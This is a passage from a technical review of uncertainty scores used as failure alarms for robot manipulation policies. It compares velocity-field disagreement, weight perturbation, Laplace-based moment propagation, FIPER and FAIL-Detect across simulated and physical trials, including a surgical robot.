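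The pairwise average is a loose upper bound on the epistemic part. In the unfamiliar scene above, the epistemic part is about 0.64, while the pairwise average (counting each policy's zero divergence from itself) is 2.25. If both policies became 99.9% certain, the epistemic part would rise only to 0.69, the ceiling for two models, while the pairwise average would rise to 3.45. VFD is therefore better suited to ranking scenes by uncertainty than to measuring the amount of uncertainty.

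The lack of an upper limit may even help with ranking. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a score called DECU, which can't exceed log M for M models. In one test with reworded instructions, DECU was at that limit and no longer changed with the wording.

The KL divergence between two flow-matching policies would normally require the probability of each finished chunk, which takes too much computation. Römer and colleagues prove an identity that avoids this. With τ again standing for the progress of the flow, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk),

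KL(A, B) = ∫ τ/(1 − τ) × E‖v_A(x, τ) − v_B(x, τ)‖² dτ.

Here v_A and v_B are the velocities that the two networks output for the same unfinished chunk x, and E averages over the unfinished chunks that policy A produces.

The identity follows from the rate at which the divergence grows during the flow. Both policies start from the same Gaussian noise, so the divergence is zero at τ = 0. Its growth rate at any later moment is the average product of the models' difference in velocity and their difference in the slope of the log-probability at x. For straight-line flow matching, that slope equals (τv − x)/(1 − τ). The x cancels when we subtract one model's slope from the other's, leaving τ/(1 − τ) times the difference in velocities. The growth rate is therefore τ/(1 − τ) times the average squared velocity difference, and integrating it over the whole flow gives the identity.

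For example, if each policy outputs a single number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the two centres are 1 apart, the velocities differ by (1 − τ)/((1 − τ)² + τ²). The integral is then 0.5, which matches the standard formula for two bell curves.

The software draws starting noise and runs policy A's flow. At chosen moments, it also runs policy B's network on A's unfinished action chunk and records how far the two velocities differ. The noise affects which unfinished chunks the networks receive, but it can't create a difference by itself, so two identical policies would score exactly zero for any draw.

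The factor τ/(1 − τ) is 0.11 at τ = 0.1 and 9 at τ = 0.9, so it gives much more weight to disagreement once the chunk is nearly formed. This fits the tests, in which disagreement measured later was more informative. With four models, using only τ = 0.8 did not reduce accuracy.

The factor also grows without limit as τ approaches 1, so the full score depends on the number of solver steps. If training errors left a constant gap between the two velocities, the score would be 1.9 times the squared gap with ten steps and 4.2 times with 100. A threshold calibrated at one step count would be wrong at the other. The version for monitoring a running robot largely avoids this problem because it evaluates the disagreement at a few fixed values of τ.

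### What a second model costs

Training a large policy from scratch twice would take too much compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained model several times, shuffling the data differently each time. The members of the resulting ensemble share their pretraining, so if fine-tuning didn't correct an error from pretraining, they would all produce the same wrong action.

They measured computation time with SmolVLA, a fairly small VLA that took 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk of actions on an RTX 5090 graphics card. The accuracy figures come from rollouts on a physical robot arm, where VFD detected failures better than the other scores they compared.

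| Models compared | Values of τ | Chunks | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned policies | 4 | 8 | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two fine-tuned policies | 4 | 8 | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two fine-tuned policies | 1 | 8 | 72% | 49 ms |
| Two fine-tuned policies | 1 | 1 | 70% | 32 ms |
| One policy and a noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 68% | 29 ms |

The two-policy version works almost as well with much less computation. Using one chunk and one value of τ, instead of eight chunks and four values, lost three percentage points and reduced the added time by almost two thirds.

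The noisy copy is the first policy with random noise added to its weights, and it takes the place of a separately trained second policy. The software draws the noise once and then keeps it fixed. This saves a training run but hardly any time per decision, because the copy still has to process the camera images and the instruction itself. Adding noise only to the part of the network that generates actions would avoid that step, but balanced accuracy never exceeded 62% with that version.

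This approach also requires choosing how much noise to add. Römer and colleagues tried eight levels for each of two parts of the network. Balanced accuracy was 66% to 68% over a moderate range of levels and fell below 46%, worse than guessing, when the noise on the vision-language part was strongest. Römer and colleagues don't mention using separate rollouts to choose the levels, so the 68% may be slightly optimistic.

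### Perturbing the weights in a few directions

Lee and Har, in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, build a whole method on noisy copies, called perturbation-based failure detection (PFD). To each selected weight matrix of the policy they add

ΔW = (σ/√d_in) × A Bᵀ.

Here d_in is the number of inputs to the layer, A and B are tall, narrow matrices of standard Gaussian random numbers with r columns each, and σ sets the strength of the perturbation. Multiplying two narrow matrices produces a full-sized one from fewer random numbers. With r = 64, a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns takes about 262,000 random numbers instead of 4.2 million. This σ applies to weights inside the network, so it isn't comparable with the sigma of action noise. It also isn't comparable between different values of r, because each entry of ΔW has a standard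 deviation of σ√(r/d_in).

In the main experiments, Lee and Har perturbed the vision-language part of π0.5, a flow-matching policy, to make four copies that did not change during a rollout. The original and the four copies all started from the same noise. The score is the variance of each number in the action chunk across the five models, averaged over the chunk and then over the last five decisions. The robot always executes the original policy's chunk.

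The main baseline, called sampling, computes the same variance from five chunks of the unaltered policy, each generated from different starting noise. The two scores use the same formula, number of chunks and averaging, and differ only in what makes the chunks vary. Comparing them is therefore the best-controlled test available of whether varying the model gives a better warning than varying the noise.

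Fixing the starting noise doesn't remove all harmless variety. Some starting noise leads to the left route and some to the right, with a boundary in between. If the noise lies near that boundary, two models with slightly different weights can take different routes and produce finished chunks 20 centimetres apart. VFD is less affected because it compares velocities at the same unfinished chunk instead of letting the two flows drift apart.

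### The same variance from two sources

Lee and Har ran 500 rollouts on each of twelve LIBERO-PRO task sets, one for each combination of four LIBERO groups and three kinds of change. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed rollouts from successful ones. It includes action-chunk entropy (ACE), which Lee and Har computed from the same chunks as the sampling baseline.

| Task set | Successful rollouts | PFD | Sampling | ACE |
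|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, changed positions | 43.8% | 0.961 | 0.943 | 0.837 |
| Object, changed positions | 21.0% | 0.640 | 0.484 | 0.428 |
| Goal, changed positions | 32.8% | 0.891 | 0.848 | 0.885 |
| LIBERO-10, changed positions | 11.0% | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.911 |
| Spatial, changed surroundings | 42.2% | 0.823 | 0.794 | 0.888 |
| Object, changed surroundings | 75.8% | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.779 |
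| Goal, changed surroundings | 51.6% | 0.874 | 0.736 | 0.906 |
| LIBERO-10, changed surroundings | 70.8% | 0.872 | 0.838 | 0.921 |
| Spatial, changed objects | 97.8% | 0.947 | 0.877 | 0.844 |
| Object, changed objects | 93.6% | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.848 |
| Goal, changed objects | 84.8% | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.951 |
| LIBERO-10, changed objects | 66.6% | 0.878 | 0.849 | 0.914 |
| Average | | 0.866 | 0.814 | 0.843 |

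PFD beat sampling on all twelve sets, which would be very unlikely if the source of variation made no difference. But almost half of the total gain came from two sets, Object with changed positions and Goal with changed surroundings, and the gain on the other ten was modest, averaging 0.033. Some individual figures are also uncertain, such as those for Spatial with changed objects, where only 11 of the 500 rollouts failed.

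The largest gain came where sampling did slightly worse than guessing, probably because policies often reach for the place where an object stood during training, as Zhou and colleagues saw when they designed LIBERO-PRO. Every sample then goes to the same wrong place, so the variance is low. In one failure that Lee and Har describe, the arm grasped a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate used to be, and PFD's score crossed the alarm threshold before the task failed. But PFD's AUROC was 0.640, so it missed much of this behaviour too.

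ACE uses ordinary sampled chunks, yet it beat PFD on six of the twelve sets, including all three LIBERO-10 sets. Replacing variance with binned entropy raised the average AUROC of sampling by 0.029, while replacing the starting noise with weight perturbations raised it by 0.052. Part of ACE's gain may come from ignoring rotation and gripper commands, which the variance includes. Lee and Har didn't try binned entropy on the perturbed models' chunks, so it isn't clear whether the two gains would add together.

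PFD's advantage was also less consistent with an alarm threshold, which was calibrated on 50 successful rollouts from standard LIBERO with a target of 5% false alarms. Its balanced accuracy averaged 76.0%, compared with 71.2% for sampling, but was lower than sampling's on four sets. With only the original model and one perturbed copy, PFD's AUROC averaged 0.852, still above the 0.814 for five ordinary samples.

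On a physical arm, Lee and Har fine-tuned π0.5 with 50 demonstrations of putting a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. Thirty rollouts succeeded and 20 failed.

| Score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 0.948 | 91% |
| PFD | 0.862 | 83% |
| PCA-KMeans | 0.822 | 73% |
| Sampling | 0.803 | 80% |
| ACE | 0.716 | 73% |

Random network distillation and PCA-KMeans don't use actions. They measure how unfamiliar the policy's internal features are relative to those from successful rollouts. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity may have predicted failure well in a test with one task and one kind of change. On the twelve simulated sets, the two scores averaged only 0.736 and 0.625. With so few physical rollouts, the 0.06 gap between PFD and sampling is about one standard error of either figure, so the physical test adds little to the simulated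 comparison.

### How strong the perturbation should be

For a small perturbation, the change in the action is roughly proportional to σ, so PFD's variance grows with σ² in every scene. An experiment that pooled decisions from many perturbation strengths, as Singh and colleagues did with action noise, would probably find that PFD also tracks σ closely. But the size of the perturbation's effect also depends on the observation, because the perturbation passes through the network, whereas noise added to the action contributes the same variance whatever the observation.

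A fixed σ can therefore still give a useful measurement, but only if the value is right. On standard LIBERO-10, π0.5 gave its best AUROC, 0.892, at σ = 0.6. OpenVLA-OFT did best at σ = 0.05, with an AUROC of 0.958, even though this policy is deterministic and ordinary sampling gives no signal for it. But the best σ differed twelvefold between the two policies, and Lee and Har perturbed a different part of each.

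The physical robot needed yet another value of σ, although it also ran π0.5. Lee and Har chose it using 30 rollouts with the green cup, 10 of which failed. The AUROC peaked at 0.750 with σ = 0.1 and was nearly as high at 0.05 and 0.15. It dropped to 0.655 at σ = 0.2 and to 0.400 at σ = 0.3.

At a noise strength σ of 0.3, half the value that worked best in simulation, the score ranked failures as safer than successes more often than not. A team that copied the simulation setting to its robot could end up with an alarm that is worse than none. Lee and Har emphasise that PFD requires no training, but finding a good σ this way requires recordings of failures, which such scores are supposed to do without.

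### The dropout argument

The same difficulty came up a decade earlier with dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed leaving dropout on after training, running the network repeatedly, and interpreting the spread of the outputs as uncertainty about the model. Osband objected the same year that, with a fixed dropout rate, the distribution over weights doesn't narrow as data accumulate. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) recounts this argument.

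A network with a single unit shows the problem. Suppose every training example has the answer 10, and dropout switches the unit off 10% of the time. The trained network outputs 10 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the standard deviation of its outputs is 3, whether it saw ten examples or ten million. If the engineer had chosen a dropout rate of 50%, the standard deviation would be 5.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general version as a lemma. Copying every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, so its spread can't show how often the network has seen something. The paper calls the lemma "somewhat contrived", and the lemma allows the spread to be larger for some inputs than for others. Like PFD's score, a dropout score may therefore rank scenes usefully even though its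 overall size is arbitrary.

The main answer to Osband's objection to fixed dropout rates was to learn the rate from the data. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) does this during training, and in a reinforcement-learning test the agent's uncertainty fell as it collected more data. This did not resolve every objection to the Bayesian interpretation. Ghahramani, who had co-written the original proposal, found with Hron and Matthews in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the framework can have an ill-defined training objective, among other faults.

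A more recent method, *Rate-In* (2024), adjusts the dropout rates while the network is in use so that dropout loses only a set amount of information. It reached the same final rates from any starting rate. The engineer still has to choose the permitted loss, but this setting has a clearer meaning than a dropout rate.

Lee and Har point out that dropout is hard to apply directly to pretrained VLAs that were not trained with it. Their own perturbations avoid this problem but are open to Osband's objection. The formula for ΔW has no term for the training data, so the perturbation is equally strong in a direction whether thousands of demonstrations constrain it or none do.

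Each member of a trained ensemble has to fit the demonstrations, so the members tend to agree in familiar scenes because of the data, not because an engineer chose a small noise level. They may also agree in unfamiliar scenes if they started out alike. To prevent this, Osband and colleagues add a different fixed random network to each member. Training can cancel this network's effect where there are data, but the members still differ elsewhere. Römer and colleagues don't add these networks to their robot ensembles, whose members start from shared pretrained weights.

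### A variance that shrinks with the number of solver steps

A Laplace approximation estimates from the data how far to vary each weight, without training a second policy. It treats the plausible weights as a Gaussian distribution around the trained ones. The curvature of the training loss sets the distribution's width, so weights that the data determine well vary little. For large networks, researchers usually apply it only to the last layer.

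The obvious next step is to draw many sets of weights and generate a chunk with each. BayesDiff, a 2024 method for diffusion models, instead updates the mean and variance of the unfinished chunk at every solver step. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that with this method the variance due to the weights shrinks towards zero as the number of solver steps T grows. It shouldn't, because extra steps make the chunk more accurate but add no information about the weights.

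The cause is an independence assumption. A real draw of weights stays the same from the first solver step to the last, so its errors point in a consistent direction and accumulate. BayesDiff in effect treats each step's error as a new draw, and independent errors partly cancel. Suppose the weights cause a velocity error with variance 1, and each of T steps moves the chunk by 1/T of the velocity:

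- If the same error applies at every step, the total error is T × (1/T) times that error, with variance 1.
- If the errors are independent, their variances add up to T × (1/T)² = 1/T.

With 100 steps, the independent version gives 0.01 instead of 1. In a real flow, later steps also stretch or compress earlier errors. The proof assumes that the velocity changes with the state at a rate of at most L, so the steps together can multiply the variance by at most e^(2L). This factor doesn't depend on T, so the variance still falls at least as fast as a constant divided by T. In a two-dimensional test with 100 steps, BayesDiff's variance estimate was 1/46 of the variance that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues obtained by running 4,000 draws of the weights. Doubling the number of steps halved BayesDiff's estimate.

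Their correction, Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP), also tracks the covariance C between the unfinished chunk and the weights. In the simplified example, C is i/T after i steps. The next step adds 2C/T + 1/T² to the variance, whereas BayesDiff adds only 1/T². The variance after i steps is therefore (i/T)², which reaches 1 at the end for any T. In the two-dimensional test, CoMP came within 1% of the reference.

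A uniformly smaller variance wouldn't affect an alarm with a conformal threshold, because the threshold would shrink with it. But BayesDiff also ranked observations wrongly. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues used 6,000 draws of the weights to identify the 30 most and 30 least uncertain observations in three simulated tasks. BayesDiff put at most 40% of them in the right group, and its ranking changed with the number of steps. CoMP put 77% to 93% in the right group, and its ranking was stable.

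These comparisons show that CoMP computes the consequences of the Laplace approximation correctly, but not that the approximation captures the policy's epistemic uncertainty. With the ordinary last layer, the scores barely changed when an instruction went from "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl" to "Put the fruit in the bowl", although vaguer wording generally made the policy fail more often. The last layer's inputs may no longer contain enough detail about the instruction. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues therefore added the policy's image and language features to those inputs, with weights of zero so that the actions stayed the same. The scores then rose as the wording became vaguer.

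They tested failure detection on three simulated manipulation tasks from robomimic and on nine LIBERO-90 tasks that were not in the policy's fine-tuning data. The table shows balanced accuracy. All methods using a Laplace approximation have the extended last layer.

| Method | robomimic | LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 74.0% | 66.4% |
| CoMP, using derivatives | 76.0% | 67.9% |
| CoMP, using test points | 77.3% | 79.4% |
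| Many draws of the last layer, each run in full | 77.2% | 76.3% |
| VFD with two separately trained policies | 83.1% | not tested |

The two versions of CoMP estimate the effect of a solver step on the variance differently. The first uses derivatives at the current mean, and the second runs the network at a set of points around it. Only the second version improved much on BayesDiff on LIBERO-90. It needs as many network runs per step as the table's "many draws" method (225 on robomimic and 141 on LIBERO-90), and on robomimic the two were practically equal.

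How the models are made to differ seems to matter more than how precisely their disagreement is computed. On robomimic, VFD reached 76.9% with 16 draws from the Laplace approximation and 83.1% with two separately trained policies. The approximation varies only the last layer, whereas separate training can change every layer.

CoMP is also slow. On an A100 graphics card, the version with test points took 1.85 seconds per decision for π0.5 and 3.38 seconds for SmolVLA, which outputs longer chunks. All the single-policy estimators that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues timed took at least half a second, but the robot in Bolla's experiments made a new decision every quarter of a second.

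## Failure-detection trials in simulation and on physical robots

Researchers test uncertainty scores as failure alarms in much the same way. They run a policy repeatedly, compute the score at every decision, and label each rollout as a success or a failure. They set the alarm threshold using separate successful rollouts, then count how many failures the alarm detects and how many successes it wrongly flags, and record how early each alarm came. To produce enough failures, they usually change conditions such as an object's size or starting position.

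Balanced accuracy ignores when an alarm sounds, so an alarm that waited for the time limit and then flagged every unfinished rollout would score 100%. In their FIPER trial, Römer and colleagues therefore added timestep-wise accuracy, which gives a correct alarm less credit the later it sounds. A correct alarm after 30% of the time limit, for example, counts as 0.7 instead of 1. By this measure, an alarm that waits for the limit scores only 50%, the same as one that never sounds or one that sounds at the start of every rollout.

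Each rollout has to continue after an alarm to show whether it would have failed. The trials can therefore show that high scores and failures go together, but not that stopping the robot would have prevented harm, since the alarm may come after a glass has already broken. The labels also record task failure rather than safety, so an alarm while the robot crushes a bottle counts as false if the bottle still ends up in the basket.

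### STAC and FAIL-Detect

STAC, which compares successive batches of planned actions, did well in its original 2024 trial. Agia and colleagues calibrated it on 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for the physical one. In a simulation of two mobile robots closing a box, it caught 99% of failures and flagged 6% of successes. The variance of the sampled actions caught only 26% of failures and flagged 4% of successes. On a physical robot pushing a chair under a table, STAC caught eight of ten failures and variance caught six. Each method also flagged one of ten successes.

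In a test made up mostly of rollouts where the policy was consistently wrong, STAC caught only 44% of failures.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine scores, including STAC, in a framework called FAIL-Detect. They tested the scores on four simulated tasks, with and without a 10-centimetre upward camera shift during the rollout. For the flow-matching policies, they used at least 747 successful rollouts per task for calibration and 1,000 or 2,000 rollouts per setting for testing, far more than most trials of this kind.

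The score that did best overall, logpZO, uses only observations. It requires a flow-matching network that maps observations to noise, whereas a policy's network maps noise to actions. Let o be an observation (image features and the robot's state) and z a random sample of Gaussian noise. During training, the network receives the mixture o + s(z − o), for s between 0 and 1, and learns to output z − o. To score a new observation, the software gives it to the network at s = 0, adds the output to the observation, and takes the squared length of the result. Xu and colleagues reason that a familiar observation should map to ordinary noise and an unfamiliar one to an improbable value.

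This explanation doesn't fit the single step in their implementation. At s = 0 the network receives only o, and z is independent of o, so the best possible output is the average of z − o, which is −o. Adding o gives zero, not a typical draw of noise. The score therefore measures how far the network's output is from −o. That error should be small on familiar observations and larger on unfamiliar ones, so the score can still be a good warning, but it isn't a probability.

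With the best FAIL-Detect score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a physical two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. But an engineer has to pick a score in advance, and no single score was best everywhere. logpZO had the best result in more than half of the simulated comparisons and STAC in a quarter. logpZO took 0.04 seconds per decision, compared with 1.45 for STAC, which sampled 256 action chunks each time.

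The trials on physical robots included few failures. Some test sets contained only two, so the share of failures detected could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Thresholds set under ordinary conditions also worked badly when conditions changed. When the robot started with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, some scores flagged nearly every success. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged successes deserved an alarm, because the robot moved slowly or jerkily. They got better results by recalibrating on successes from the changed setting, but a robot that meets an unexpected change has no such recordings.

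### Combining unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions

FIPER combines action-chunk entropy (ACE) with random network distillation (RND), which uses two networks to recognise unfamiliar observations. The target network has fixed random weights, and the predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs on observations from successful rollouts. Because the predictor is trained only on these observations, the distance between the two networks' outputs tends to grow as observations become less familiar. In FIPER, both networks take the policy's internal features as input instead of raw images, which filters out many visual details that the policy ignores.

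FIPER raises an alarm only when both RND and ACE are high, because either score alone often gives false alarms. RND can be high because a block is unfamiliar, even if the policy handles it well, and ACE can be high because the demonstrators did the task in different ways. With time-varying thresholds, raising an alarm when either score was high caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes, compared with 35% for FIPER.

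The table gives balanced accuracy for each task. PCA-KMeans also measures unfamiliarity, by the distance to the nearest cluster of features seen in successful rollouts.

| Task | Test rollouts | STAC | logpZO | PCA-KMeans | RND | ACE | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks, simulated | 400 | 48% | 67% | 56% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks, simulated | 800 | 66% | 69% | 75% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
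| Push-T, simulated | 300 | 71% | 55% | 58% | 55% | 71% | 71% |
| Folding a rope, physical | 20 | 67% | 65% | 65% | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Pushing a chair, physical | 20 | 88% | 92% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Average | | 68% | 69% | 61% | 67% | 74% | 78% |

The ranking of failure detectors changes from task to task. logpZO was the best detector on the sorting task but was close to guessing on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. STAC did slightly worse than guessing on sorting but tied for best on Push-T. PCA-KMeans was best on the stacking task, but on the chair task it flagged every rollout and so could not distinguish failures from successes.

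FIPER's four-point lead over ACE comes almost entirely from the chair task. Across the three simulated tasks, with 1,500 test rollouts, both methods averaged 70%. On the chair task, adding RND cut the share of successful rollouts that were flagged from 40% to 7%, a difference of about four rollouts. This trial is therefore weak evidence that a combined alarm is better, though it may well be.

Requiring both scores also delays the alarm. In the rope task, the alarm sounded after 13% of the time limit on average with ACE alone, and after 33% with FIPER. ACE therefore had higher timestep-wise accuracy in that task, at 75% compared with 68%. Averaged over all five tasks, timestep-wise accuracy was 65% for FIPER, 63% for ACE, 60% for logpZO and 57% for STAC.

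All these figures are somewhat optimistic because Römer and colleagues chose each score's window length and threshold type by its timestep-wise accuracy on the same tasks they report. FIPER could benefit more from this because it has two windows to adjust. An alarm that flags about a third of successes would also be hard to use in a factory. Römer and colleagues note that FIPER may not be accurate enough for an assembly line, where false alarms are costly.

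### Failed rollouts last longer

Many failed trials run until the time limit, which favours running totals such as STAC's. Römer and colleagues tested this by computing several scores both as a running total and over a sliding window, with the same kind of constant threshold. The running totals raised alarms late but were sometimes more accurate, and they did much better on tasks where failures lasted far longer than successes.

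Results on Push-T also suggest that the length of the score history matters. Agia and colleagues had reported a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC with a running total. FIPER's test reused their published rollouts with a window of 15 decisions, and STAC reached only 71%. The two groups also used different threshold levels, which may explain part of the gap.

FAIL-Detect's results show that STAC's alarms can come late. In a simulated task where the robot moves a can into a bin, successful rollouts took 116 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 14, while STAC's alarms came after 384 steps on average. A timer set to 200 steps would have sounded much earlier, and almost never during a successful rollout. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with one that varied over time, its alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, but its accuracy fell in three of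 them.

Rollout length also matters when the score is not a running total, because a longer rollout has more chances to cross the threshold. Suppose the score is a new random number at every decision, successes last 20 decisions and failures last 40. If the threshold flags 10% of successes, a failure is missed only if both of its 20-decision halves stay below the threshold. This happens 81% of the time (0.9²), so the alarm catches 19% of failures. If the threshold flags 35% of successes, as FIPER did, the alarm catches 58% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of 61%. This matches the average for PCA-KMeans in the table, even though the random score contains no information about the robot.

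The effect would be smaller for most real scores, because neighbouring decisions have similar scores and offer fewer separate chances. FIPER's 78% is also well above 61%. But Römer and colleagues' baselines don't include a timer or a random score, so it is unclear how much of each result comes from rollout length. Cutting failures and successes to the same length before comparing them would remove the advantage that comes from length.

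### Entropy in larger policies

The policies tested in FIPER each perform one task. Römer and colleagues also tested failure detection on pretrained generalist policies in their later work on velocity-field disagreement (VFD) between fine-tuned policies. They calibrated every score on 20 successful rollouts per simulated task and ten per physical task.

VFD's balanced accuracy averaged 72%, with 64% on Push-T, 79% on LIBERO-Plus and 73% on a physical arm. The strongest baseline, logpZO, averaged 64%. The arm's tasks were to put a bowl on a plate, stack a bowl on three others, and put a Lego brick in a drawer and close the drawer. To cause failures, Römer and colleagues added unfamiliar objects to the background, such as fruit or a pan.

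VFD's advantage was fewer false alarms. It flagged 19% of successes, compared with 42% for logpZO. Together with the balanced accuracies, these rates imply that VFD caught only about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%. VFD averaged 60% timestep-wise accuracy, at most two points ahead of the best baseline.

ACE averaged 61%, down from 74% in the FIPER trial. On the physical arm, neither ACE nor STAC exceeded 54%, which is close to guessing. ACE may have done worse because a generalist policy learns from more varied demonstrations, which would raise ACE's threshold. The policy may also be consistently wrong, in which case the entropy is low.

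However, the difference between small and large policies can't fully explain the results. In the VFD trial, ACE reached only 55% on Push-T, where the policy was small and trained from scratch, compared with 71% on Push-T in the FIPER trial. On LIBERO-Plus, where the policy was a generalist, ACE's average implies a balanced accuracy of roughly 75%, not far below VFD's. ACE also worked well on the generalist π0.5 in Lee and Har's simulated tests.

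How the researchers computed ACE may also matter. FIPER fixes the width of the cells in advance. In another part of the VFD paper, which compares uncertainty with success rates on different tasks, Römer and colleagues instead set the width to 3% of the current samples' range. Eight evenly spread samples then have an entropy of 3 bits whether they span 20 centimetres or 2 millimetres. If the failure-detection test used the same version, ACE was much less able to distinguish close agreement from wide scatter.

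In the FIPER trial, ACE's long window may also have improved its accuracy somewhat because failed runs last longer than successful ones. A fair test would use the same version of ACE, with the same window and the same method of setting the threshold, on both small and large policies.

### Surgical robots and failures that start outside the policy

The largest physical trial from 2026 with published counts used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested failure detection on 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts. Of these, 80 failures and 40 successes came from the physical robot, which pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt. The rest came from simulations of picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post.

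The uncertainty score comes from a world model, a network that learns how camera images normally change after a given series of actions. After four actions, the software takes the new camera image, runs the model backwards to find the noise that would have produced it, and uses the squared length of that noise as the score. A high score means the actions did not have their usual visible effect. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the method detected 95.6% of failures and wrongly flagged 2.5% of successes. With a fixed camera, it detected only 46.2% of failures.

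Action-based scores did much worse. ACE detected 29.4% of failures, and the disagreement between three separately trained policies detected 32.2%. But Huang and colleagues deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by freezing the camera image, moving the tissue or making the needle slip from the gripper. The other 90 were the policy's own mistakes. The results are different when the two groups are separated using the published counts.

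| Score | Policy's own failures caught (of 90) | Induced failures caught (of 230) | Successes flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, wrist camera | 88% | 99% | 2 |
| logpZO, wrist camera | 58% | 63% | 2 |
| Disagreement of three policies | 53% | 24% | 2 |
| ACE | 53% | 20% | 0 |

Both action-based scores came close to logpZO on the policy's own failures but, as expected, missed many induced ones. Even a perfect measure of the policy's uncertainty can miss a fault elsewhere in the robot, such as in the gripper. If the camera image freezes, the policy keeps receiving a familiar view and may produce the same confident actions as before. ACE detected none of the ten frozen-camera failures and none of the 20 in which the needle slipped.

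Even among the policy's own failures, ACE caught 39 of 40 in the needle task but only nine of the other 50. Huang and colleagues also counted a failure as caught only if the score was above the threshold at some point after the failure had begun. This favours detection over prediction, because an early warning that faded before then did not count.

The calibrated threshold also limited how many failures ACE caught. Huang and colleagues calibrated each task on 19 successful rollouts with a target of 5% false alarms, so the threshold was the highest score in any of the 19. In the tissue task, entropy rose in most of the 40 failures but never exceeded this threshold, so ACE caught none of them. When Huang and colleagues instead chose the threshold afterwards, allowing 5% false alarms among the test successes, ACE caught 80%. Across all four tasks, this change raised ACE's share of failures caught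 from 29% to 54%.

In the same trial, Huang and colleagues drew 16 predictions of the next view from their world model and used their spread as a score. This caught only 4% of failures with the wrist camera, while using the same model to score the view that actually followed caught 95.6%. The spread reflects only how variable the model expects the outcome to be, so it can stay low when something unexpected happens. Waiting for the actual view delays the alarm, however, which came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began. That may be too late if the instrument is already pulling on tissue.

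In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) instead trained a generalist policy to output its own uncertainty. LM-X predicts a variance along with each velocity in its flow. The training loss penalises both large errors at low variance and unnecessarily high variance, so the network learns how large its velocity errors typically are. The model also estimates its progress and predicts the motion up to the next important event, such as closing the gripper on an object. On seven physical tasks with four types of robot, it succeeded in 73.5% of rollouts on average, compared with 50.7% for GR00T N1.7.

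In separate tests of its signals, LM-X gave an average of 1.54 seconds' warning before a failure, up from 0.93 seconds without large-scale pretraining. Warning times need to be judged alongside a false-alarm rate, because a constant alarm would also give early warning. Pretraining also made the variance better at identifying actions with large errors. But a network trained this way should output a high variance wherever the demonstrations vary, however many it was trained on. Lou and colleagues state that the variance doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty or certify safety in unfamiliar conditions. They left using these signals to trigger a recovery for future work.

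## Do the scores rank tasks, or situations within a task?

Researchers can also test an uncertainty score before the robot moves. They compute it on many starting scenes for each task, average it by task, and compare the averages with the policy's success rates. A score that measures missing training data should be high on tasks the policy usually fails. Several scores do well on this test, mostly because they separate tasks that the training demonstrations covered from those they didn't. A monitor on a running robot has to identify which attempts at a single task will fail, and the scores are much worse at that.

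### Correlations across ten tasks

Römer and colleagues tested VFD, their measure of how far two fine-tuned policies differ, on the ten long tasks of LIBERO-10. The policies had trained on 30 other LIBERO tasks and on three of these ten. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers added five randomly chosen demonstrations, fine-tuned the policies again and ran 300 rollouts. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the tasks' average scores and their success rates. The table gives the average correlation over all rounds with the sign reversed, so 1 means success always falls as the score rises.

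| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| GU | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Action-L2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Action-chunk entropy (ACE) | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |
| Token entropy | 0.10 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Perplexity | −0.04 | not applicable | not applicable |

X-VLA is a somewhat larger VLA than SmolVLA, and FastWAM is a much larger model that also learns to predict video. Like VFD, GU and Action-L2 compare two policies. GU starts both policies from the same noise and measures how much their action chunks vary. Action-L2 gives each policy its own noise and averages the distances between their chunks, so it also counts harmless variation. This may be why it performs worse than the other two.

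The token entropy and perplexity in this test measure how well the vision-language part of SmolVLA predicts its own input, and perplexity covers only the words of the instruction. They don't measure confidence in an action, because SmolVLA doesn't generate its actions as tokens. Their near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence about the confidence scores of policies that do output action tokens.

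Ten tasks is also a small sample. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of ten items averages zero, but its standard deviation is 0.33. Averaging over rounds and training runs removes only part of this noise, because the ten tasks stay the same. VFD's lead on all three policies is more convincing than the size of any single gap.

### Kernel variance and a plain count of demonstrations

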